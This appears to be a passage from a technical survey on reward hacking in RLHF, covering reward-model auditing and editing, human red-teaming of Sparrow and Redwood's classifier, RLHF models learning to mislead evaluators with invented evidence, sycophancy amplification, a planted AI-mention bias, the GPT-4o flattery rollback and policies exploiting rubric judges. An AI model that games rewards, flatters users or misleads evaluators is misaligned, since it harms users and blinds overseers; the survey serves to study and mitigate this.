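The Auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* is a small network that estimates $A$, the probability that a response is genuinely good, from the reward model's internal activations. Its examples of good responses are the preferred responses in the original data. To find examples of exploits, the researchers give each of the attacker's responses a suspicion score

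$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the attacker's response's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. $C$ is the cosine similarity between two shifts in the activations, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the attacker's. Suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the attacker's 4, so that $G = 2$. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction ($C = 0.9$), the suspicion score is 0.2 and the attacker's response may just be better. If $C = 0.1$, the suspicion score is 1.8 and the response is probably an exploit.

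The policy then trains on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where γ is 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. In a test on 500 good responses and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, $A$ averaged 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. Squaring turns these into multipliers of 0.79 and 0.04. The reward model's own average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.02, so its activations evidently contained information that its final score did not reflect. As the earlier table shows, the Auditor brought sycophancy and length close to the starting model's levels with almost no loss of helpfulness. Code gaming fell much more than with the other methods but was still nearly five times the starting rate.

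Developers need access to the reward model's activations, and training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The gate also blurs distinctions among good responses, whose rankings before and after gating had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.75. The gate needs scores with a meaningful zero, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it. An ordinary reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so developers would have to set a meaningful one before using the method.

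The paper reports error rates of 4% to 9%, and an average probability of 0.82 that the Auditor ranks a random good response above a random exploit. A detector with those error rates would reach at least 0.85 on this measure in every task. The two figures presumably come from different sets of responses, and the error rates may be higher on other responses.

According to the paper, a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so the gated reward is still a fixed target, and a policy could gain from any exploit the Auditor misses. The paper's defence is that the Auditor has already faced an attacker trained to evade it, while an ordinary policy applies milder pressure. That is reasonable for the kinds of exploit the attacker tried, but the evidence for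 other kinds is less reassuring. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length recognised each other's exploits fairly well, with ranking probabilities of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test exploits involved code, the probabilities were 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Editing the scores directly

HARVE edits the weights $w$ in the reward model's last layer, where the score is $w \cdot h$ for activations $h$. For each category in which a reward model does badly, the researchers take the training pairs that it misranks and average the difference in activations between the flawed and good answers. These averages define the directions to correct. If $P$ projects onto the space they span, the new weights are

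$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

At α = 1 the score no longer depends on those directions. The researchers chose α on separate pairs, and the best values were between 1.1 and 2.5. Values above 1 reverse the dependence. At α = 1.25 the reward model penalises what it used to reward, but only a quarter as strongly. At α = 2.5 the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward.

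In the targeted categories, the eight models' average accuracy rose from 62% to 86%. (*HARVE* reports a gain of 21.1 points in its text, but a simple average of its per-model results gives 24.) Fine-tuning on pairs from the same training set, mixed with general preference data, reached 70% at best. Accuracy in the other categories rose by about a point on average, though three models lost up to 1.9 points. On the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, seven of the eight models improved overall, but one model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 36% to 29%.

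The edit needs no further training, adds no computation to scoring and uses only about 20 training pairs per category. This makes it easy to repeat whenever someone finds a new exploit, although experts may have to write the pairs. With so few examples, the estimated directions will also pick up accidental differences between the answers. Once the edit has reversed the reward model's dependence on a direction, a policy can get a higher reward by overdoing the opposite. For example, if the direction mostly represented confidence, the edited reward model might reward needless caveats.

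*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) corrects activations before they reach the last layer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one response. The researchers compare the features before and after edits that should not change a ranking, such as adding a sentence to the worse answer that calls it helpful and safe. Each time the reward model scores a response, the method suppresses the features that those edits raised most. A second version learns adjustments that vary between responses. Both versions reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination, but they add computation to every score. Their corrections are also based on the edits that the researchers thought to try, so a policy that learned a different trick might activate features that neither version corrects.

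## Studies with human testers and labellers

Most of the repairs described so far use a rule or a language model to decide which response is worse. People can look for failures that no automated search covers, and can judge responses by the standard that developers care about. But they are slow and sometimes prefer the wrong response.

### Testers who try to break a named rule

DeepMind used human testers to train Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue model that can search the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers wrote 23 rules for the model, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A tester saw one rule, tried to lead the model into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. A rule reward model learned from these conversations to estimate the probability that a conversation breaks a given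 rule.

Raters also picked the best of several replies, and ordinary reward models were trained on their choices. Reinforcement learning maximised the sum of the two kinds of reward, with a KL penalty. Testers then attacked the improved model, and the cycle repeated.

The best version of Sparrow generated eight candidate replies and used the one with the highest combined score. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of the testers' conversations. Among simpler versions, training on the preference reward alone made replies more popular but increased rule violations. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, and so did starting some training conversations from hostile prompts. Sparrow's resilience therefore came from both a better reward and training on the kind of conversation that testers would try.

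Glaese and colleagues checked whether testers were more effective when given a specific rule to target. Testers targeted one rule in each of 538 conversations and harm in general in another 540, for which the instructions also listed the specific rules. They were more likely to produce a violation of a rule when told to target it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people thought of trying otherwise. The general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 of those conversations revealed harms that no rule covered.

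Raters also labelled more consistently when asked specific questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 when they judged conversations against specific harm rules and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations for harm in general. A classifier trained with the rules had a 0.85 probability of ranking a random violation above a random harmless conversation, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained without them. With half the data, the classifier trained with the rules still reached 0.81.

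Training did not help with five rules, which covered stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data for these, partly to protect testers from distressing material. They also suspected that web searches supplied convincing support for bad answers. Another possible cause was that many of the raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules and may have preferred replies that broke them, in which case the preference reward counteracted the rule reward.

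Raters cannot detect some faults from a single reply, such as a habit of opening counselling replies with "Okay" or an increase in gender stereotyping. Reinforcement learning raised the score on Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, from 0.06 to 0.10. A score of 0 means an even balance and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype.

### How long a failure takes to find

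Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much harder adversarial training makes the testers' job. Their model, built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was a classifier, not a preference model. Given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, it estimated whether the fourth described a character being injured. The researchers used it to filter the output of a fixed story generator, so no policy was trained against it.

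The researchers began with about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote 1,492 descriptions of injuries and near-injuries that fooled the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Contractors made another 4,904 with a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers removed ordinary examples as they added adversarial ones, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data.

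These are the average times that contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training brought no such improvement on ordinary test data. Among 100,033 new story snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifiers missed two or three of these both before and after the training.

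The remaining failures were also milder. The original classifier missed a remark that a character's injured hand was "your only one", while the worst failure in a small sample from the final classifier only implied that someone had died earlier. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so they mostly exposed old weaknesses that the training had not fixed. The corrected counselling reward model, by contrast, seemed to have a new bias towards curt replies.

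Doubling the search time is a modest gain, and it depends on who is searching. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures than the contractors had. The search times are also weak evidence of how well the classifier would perform against a policy trained on its scores.

At 26 minutes each, people would need about 430 hours to find a thousand examples, which is about the number that Adv-RM adds. Newer datasets, such as the legal pairs in *HARVE*, reduce the work by having a language model write the flawed response. People then verify a known flaw instead of looking for an unknown one, but the search covers only flaws that someone thought to request.

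Redwood's task also suited human labelling, because the researchers chose it partly so that non-experts could recognise failures.

### When the wrong answer is convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks where failures are harder to recognise. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could tell when human evaluators were wrong.

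The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two language models. For programming, the researchers lacked enough human data to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

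Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

| Task and reward | Approval of outputs | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
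| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. (The last column counts only questions that both versions got wrong, which keeps the comparison fair but probably selects hard questions.)

The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers more consistently and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, though training had never used those tests. Evaluators were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the passages, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators far less often, so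 the problem lay mainly in the reward.

The programming result is less surprising than the others, because the reward deliberately imitated a known weakness of the evaluators. The models were also small and the time limits tight. But giving the labellers more time might not have solved the problem. The people who judged similar arguments had no time limit, yet the model trained on their judgements misled evaluators about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

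Suppose developers had used these judgements as preference labels. If a share $q$ of labellers prefers the correct answer, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when that answer leads by

$$r(\text{correct}) - r(\text{wrong}) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With the first reward model in the table, evaluators rejected the wrong answer 59% of the time before RLHF, which corresponds to a lead of 0.36 points for the correct one. Afterwards they rejected it only 35% of the time, which puts the wrong answer 0.62 points ahead. More labels from the same people would only make the reward model more certain of the wrong ranking. (The calculation is rough, because evaluators saw an argument for only one of the two answers.)

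Adversarial preference data corrects a reward model only where labellers can see the fault. If an exploit fools most labellers, the comparison meant to lower its score raises it instead, and the next policy learns to use it more. Fresh comparisons in iterated RLHF carry the same risk.

### Preference data that rewards agreement

Labellers may also favour a response because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression model used these comparisons to predict the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance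 of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses.

Training can greatly amplify a small preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect from the closed-form optimal policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree and responses that do not. The probability of agreement then changes by

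$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing response 56% of the time, all else being equal, so that it scores 0.24 points higher. If the reference policy agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, the optimal policy does so 29% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.05. A stronger KL penalty reduces the amplification in this example, but no penalty reverses it. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

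Other features of the responses can offset the effect. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy became less common when they used Claude 2's reward model in best-of-n sampling, but two kinds became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed too.

The same researchers tested labellers directly with 266 common misconceptions. Each pair contained a truthful response that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with the user. The sycophantic response was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, so the pairs were close to adversarial. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.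 On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. When the truthful response corrected the user without an explanation, the reward model scored the sycophantic one higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with users is often appropriate because users are often right. They used a language model to grade responses in three preference datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose labellers came from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user's claim was valid.

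The datasets differed when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's labellers disfavoured it by 2.3. The same adversarial pair might therefore correct a reward model in one labelling project and make it worse in another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend separately checking how labellers treat valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing the data before training. Otherwise, if most users in the data are right, even accurately labelled data might teach the model to reward agreement in general.

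Removing visibly sycophantic choices may not be enough either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model became sycophantic through DPO on pairs whose preferred and rejected responses came from two different teacher models. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 11% of the time. The paper suggests that the signal may be spread thinly over many pairs, in which case a labeller who checked them one at a time would find nothing to correct.

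### Accurate labels that teach a bias

A reward model can learn a bias even when labellers choose the better response every time. *Alignment Tampering* shows how this happens, using a policy trained to mention AI in good responses and leave it out of poor ones. The researchers built preference data from the policy's own output, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller. The biased policy defeated several robust reward models.

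Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%. With human labellers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it preferred the version without it in 79% of pairs with otherwise similar content. But the labels recorded only which response was better, and the reward model trained on them scored the version with the word higher 77% of the time. After PPO or DPO, nearly every response mentioned AI, compared with 19% at the start.

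Best-of-n sampling amplified the bias about as much as before when pairs of this kind made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset. When a policy's biased responses were only slightly better than its unbiased ones, mentions of AI still rose from 11% with one sample to 33% with the best of 16. The bias did not grow when the two kinds of response were equally good.

Fresh comparisons helped only after several rounds. The bias grew rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, both responses in most new pairs mentioned AI, so mentioning it rarely affected the labels. But the policy's quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the two were closely linked.

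People could supply the missing good, unbiased responses by writing or editing responses instead of only choosing between those the policy generates. The researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality into the policy, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether it arises in ordinary training.

### Helping labellers see the fault

One way to address label error is to make the labellers' task easier. Sparrow's named rules did this and raised agreement between raters from 0.37 to 0.53. This made the labels more consistent, but raters can still agree on a wrong label. Redwood's rewriting tool cut the time testers needed to find a failure by 35% to 41%, but it helped them search for failures rather than judge them.

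Sparrow's raters also saw the web passage behind each reply that used one. They judged 78% of the best version's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported by the passage. In a separate check of ordinary conversations, the researchers rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers as true or mostly true. Neither figure measures how much the passages improved the raters' judgement, and a reply can match its source and still be false. Although Sparrow wrote the search queries, a program retrieved the passages, so the model could not invent them the way the policies in the study by Wen and colleagues invented evidence.

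Asking a reward model a more specific question can also help. When Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, best-of-n sampling selected less sycophantic responses. For the hardest misconceptions, they had a policy write deliberately sycophantic responses and selected the best of 4,096. About 75% of the responses selected with the ordinary reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% with a judge that always preferred the truth.

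A language model that replaces human labellers can also favour agreement, because of the instructions it is given for judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

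More ambitious aids include written critiques of each response, automatically generated test cases and debates between models. Wen and colleagues did not try these aids on their own policies, and they point out that most studies of such aids have not tried them on subtle, misleading errors. Success on artificial errors may not carry over to the errors that RLHF produces. One detector scored 99.3% (where 50% is guessing) at spotting flaws that researchers had trained a model to insert, but it did little better than chance on errors from RLHF.

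A KL penalty might help the labellers as well as the reward model. In the first question-answering experiment, evaluators accepted 41% of the initial policy's wrong answers and 65% of the trained policy's. If responses become more misleading as a policy moves away from its reference, a stronger penalty or shorter rounds would give labellers responses they can still judge. The study tested evaluators only on the initial and trained policies, so it's unclear how early in training their judgement began to fail and how strong a penalty would need to be to prevent this.

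## What production training runs show

Developers have combined adversarial preference data with stronger KL penalties since the first language models trained on human preferences, but they have rarely repeated a run with one of the two removed. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what the companies did and how the models behaved, but much weaker evidence of which choice was responsible for that behaviour.

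### OpenAI's early projects

OpenAI's researchers used a KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to keep the policy from drifting too far from natural language. A coding mistake showed the limits of that protection. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL term, and training still held the policy close to natural language. The policy learned to produce fluent text that was as bad as possible.

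The project also collected fresh comparisons by having labellers judge responses while the policy was training. Even so, the policy learned to copy much of its summaries from the source text. The labellers liked copied text and often disagreed with the researchers.

Stiennon and colleagues changed the procedure in 2020. They alternated between sending labellers a large batch of comparisons and retraining on all the data collected so far, and they trained and monitored the labellers closely. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. The main runs used β = 0.05. After a correction for length, labellers preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The models were also much larger than in 2019, so it is unclear how much the new data collection contributed. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy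 took about 320 GPU-days and labelling took thousands of hours, which helps explain why such projects have few controls.

Their agreement figures also suggest that fresh comparisons are harder to label. Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a sample from the imitation-trained model with a human-written summary, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. If two people are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is wrong about 11% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second. The comparisons most likely to contain a policy's newest exploits may therefore be mislabelled about twice as often.

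Ouyang and colleagues published a rare test of the KL penalty's strength for InstructGPT. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This is direct evidence that some penalty was better than none in that setup, but it doesn't show that the same values would suit another reward model.

Despite the KL penalty, InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Adding training updates that raised the probability of pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without making labellers like the answers less. InstructGPT is weaker evidence for repeatedly collecting preference data, since most of its comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

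### Repeated collection at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic relied more on fresh comparisons, collected weekly, for the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It deployed several snapshots at once from different rounds and different points in training, so labellers saw a wider range of responses than the latest policy alone would have produced.

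The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the usual reason for collecting preference data repeatedly, which is that a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses becomes unreliable as the policy improves. It describes repeated collection as effective but expensive and slow.

Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's iterated policy to an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset, but the researchers noted that the iterated run also had about 20% more data, better training settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations. They then compared two further runs that differed in their preference data, and crowdworkers again favoured the policy trained on the mixture with iterated data. This is stronger evidence than most developers provide, and it agrees with the later simulated experiments on fresh comparisons.

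Anthropic also looked for over-optimisation by splitting its preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that when a policy was trained against one reward model, its score from the other stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples. The true reward may have stopped rising earlier, because this check detects errors specific to one half of the data but misses any labeller bias present in both.

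Meta also collected new preference comparisons over repeated rounds for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites Llama 2 and Claude as evidence that this method can significantly improve a model, but notes that outsiders lack full access to the data, models and training details. Outsiders therefore cannot separate the effect of the new comparisons from the effects of other changes between rounds.

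Llama 2's chat models also became known for refusing harmless requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Some users blamed too much RLHF. Lambert considers that explanation too simple, because the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also affected how often it refused.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version for all users, which took about 24 hours.

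OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, reported that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

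Testing changes to a reward one at a time can miss harm that they cause together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original reward scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap 0.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.3 points ahead, but all three put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of flattery over honesty would be 0.0025 times the reference policy's after one change and 7.4 times after all three.

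The sycophantic behaviour and the rollback are well documented. The explanation for the behaviour is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish runs with the individual changes removed. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

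Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to refine its training against sycophancy. Neither post measured the effect of these commitments.

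Neither post discusses KL penalties or adversarial pairs, so we can only infer whether they would have helped. A KL penalty would probably not have exposed the problem, because flattery is common in ordinary text. If the reference policy flatters users in 20% of replies, raising that share to 40% while changing nothing else adds only 0.10 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.005 points at β = 0.05. A penalty strong enough to prevent the shift could also have blocked the personality changes that OpenAI wanted.

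Adversarial pairs might have helped if someone had looked for sycophancy. In the invented example, pairs that widened the original reward's margin for the honest reply from 0.5 to 0.8 points would have kept that reply ahead after all three changes. But users liked the update in testing, so they would probably have favoured the same behaviour in new thumbs-up ratings. As in the studies of labellers who favour agreement, the people judging the pairs would have needed to recognise flattery as a fault. Testing directly for sycophancy before release would have been a simpler safeguard than adversarial pairs or a stronger KL penalty.

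### Checkable answers, rubrics and a weaker penalty

Modern training usually combines several sources of reward. In 2025 OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' preferences and agreement with its published behaviour guidelines among the things it considers. Baldo and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as an example of the move to checkable answers in mathematics and coding. Checkable rewards allow much longer training than preference models do, and in some projects reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computing power as pretraining.

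Many developers have turned to rubrics for tasks that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, usually written separately for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Baldo and colleagues cite recent reports from DeepSeek and the team behind Kimi K2.5 as examples of this approach.

Preference reward models can learn from choices that people cannot fully explain, and they are still used mainly for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where even experts may apply a written standard inconsistently. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses with a shared, calibrated rubric.

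Developers have changed how they use the KL penalty as the reward has changed. Some recent runs for reasoning models omit it, based on the earlier argument that better reasoning may require moving far from the starting model. Small experiments suggest omitting it does little harm. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models with 150 million parameters on mathematics and found that a coefficient of 0 worked about as well as the default of 0.001. That default is already close to no penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty covers the whole response, moving 100 nats subtracts only 0.1 points.

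Some KL terms in training reports also do not penalise distance from the starting model. One example is the regulariser that Baldo and colleagues attribute to Kimi K2.5.

The argument for dropping the KL penalty is weaker for runs that also use a preference model or a language model as judge, because those rewards have more errors for the policy to exploit. A developer who removes the penalty to improve performance on mathematics may also remove a restraint on the policy's answers to open-ended questions.

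### Policies exploit rubrics too

Two studies from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, show what can happen with rubric rewards. Both used small research models, so they are not evidence about any company's products, but they include comparisons that production reports usually lack.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

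| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. On an external medical benchmark, the policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in much the same way as the smaller policy did.

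On ordinary responses, the weaker judge scored only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B on a 100-point measure of accuracy against human experts' grades. As with preference reward models, accuracy on ordinary responses was a poor predictor of exploitation.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, only implied what was required, or made a related point instead. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake, but about one-seventh as often.

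All these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which did not prevent exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary it, and a stronger penalty might have done better. The training method, GRPO, also rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the coefficient alone doesn't show how strong the penalty was in practice.

They did find another use for KL divergence, as a signal of when to stop. They gave the policy the rubric in its prompt and measured how far its responses were from those it would write without the rubric. This distance should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so they would not have shown when to stop.

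### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge did not fully solve the problem. After the policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

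The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. An answer that adds ten claims, of which seven match criteria and three are false, can gain credit for the seven and lose almost nothing for the three. Responses in this run grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more incorrect claims.

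The panel's preference for the original model depends partly on its instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to count false claims and mark down long lists that contained errors. Judges who cared more about completeness might have rated the trained policy higher. Even so, a fall in factual correctness is hard to defend in medical answers, whatever weight a judge gives to length. The researchers also caution that they showed only a correlation between the rubrics' balance and the decline, because they did not train on rebalanced rubrics.

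### Changing the rubric during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline and tested a simple countermeasure. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as judge, and checked progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much for the same amount of text. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, many responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

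A fixed rubric encourages such templates because the same shortcut earns credit at every step. The researchers therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Within a step, they scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. They always used the full rubric for evaluation.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores reached during training hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. This fits the researchers' analysis, in which removing criteria changes only the scale of the average policy update and makes the reward for any single criterion less steady,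 so a shortcut still earns reward whenever its criterion is kept.

The smaller gains are uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical questions with half the criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2% late in training and the other 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it comes from a single run. The paper gives no KL coefficient, so its results do not show whether dropout could replace a KL penalty or would work better alongside one.

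Dropping 60% of the rubric's criteria was too much, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse in medicine than with the full rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's responses did worse still, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Other researchers try to correct the rubric before training, much as adversarial pairs correct a reward model. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to repair defects in generated rubrics, and presents this as a complement to methods such as dropout. Developers can also add criteria that penalise known tricks, such as lengthy self-praise meant to impress the judge, but as with adversarial pairs, someone has to find the trick first.

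Detecting reward hacking is easier to study when researchers know what the policy might exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can identify when a policy begins to exploit them. They use this setup to compare how easily policies discover and exploit different biases, and to develop an automated agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation.
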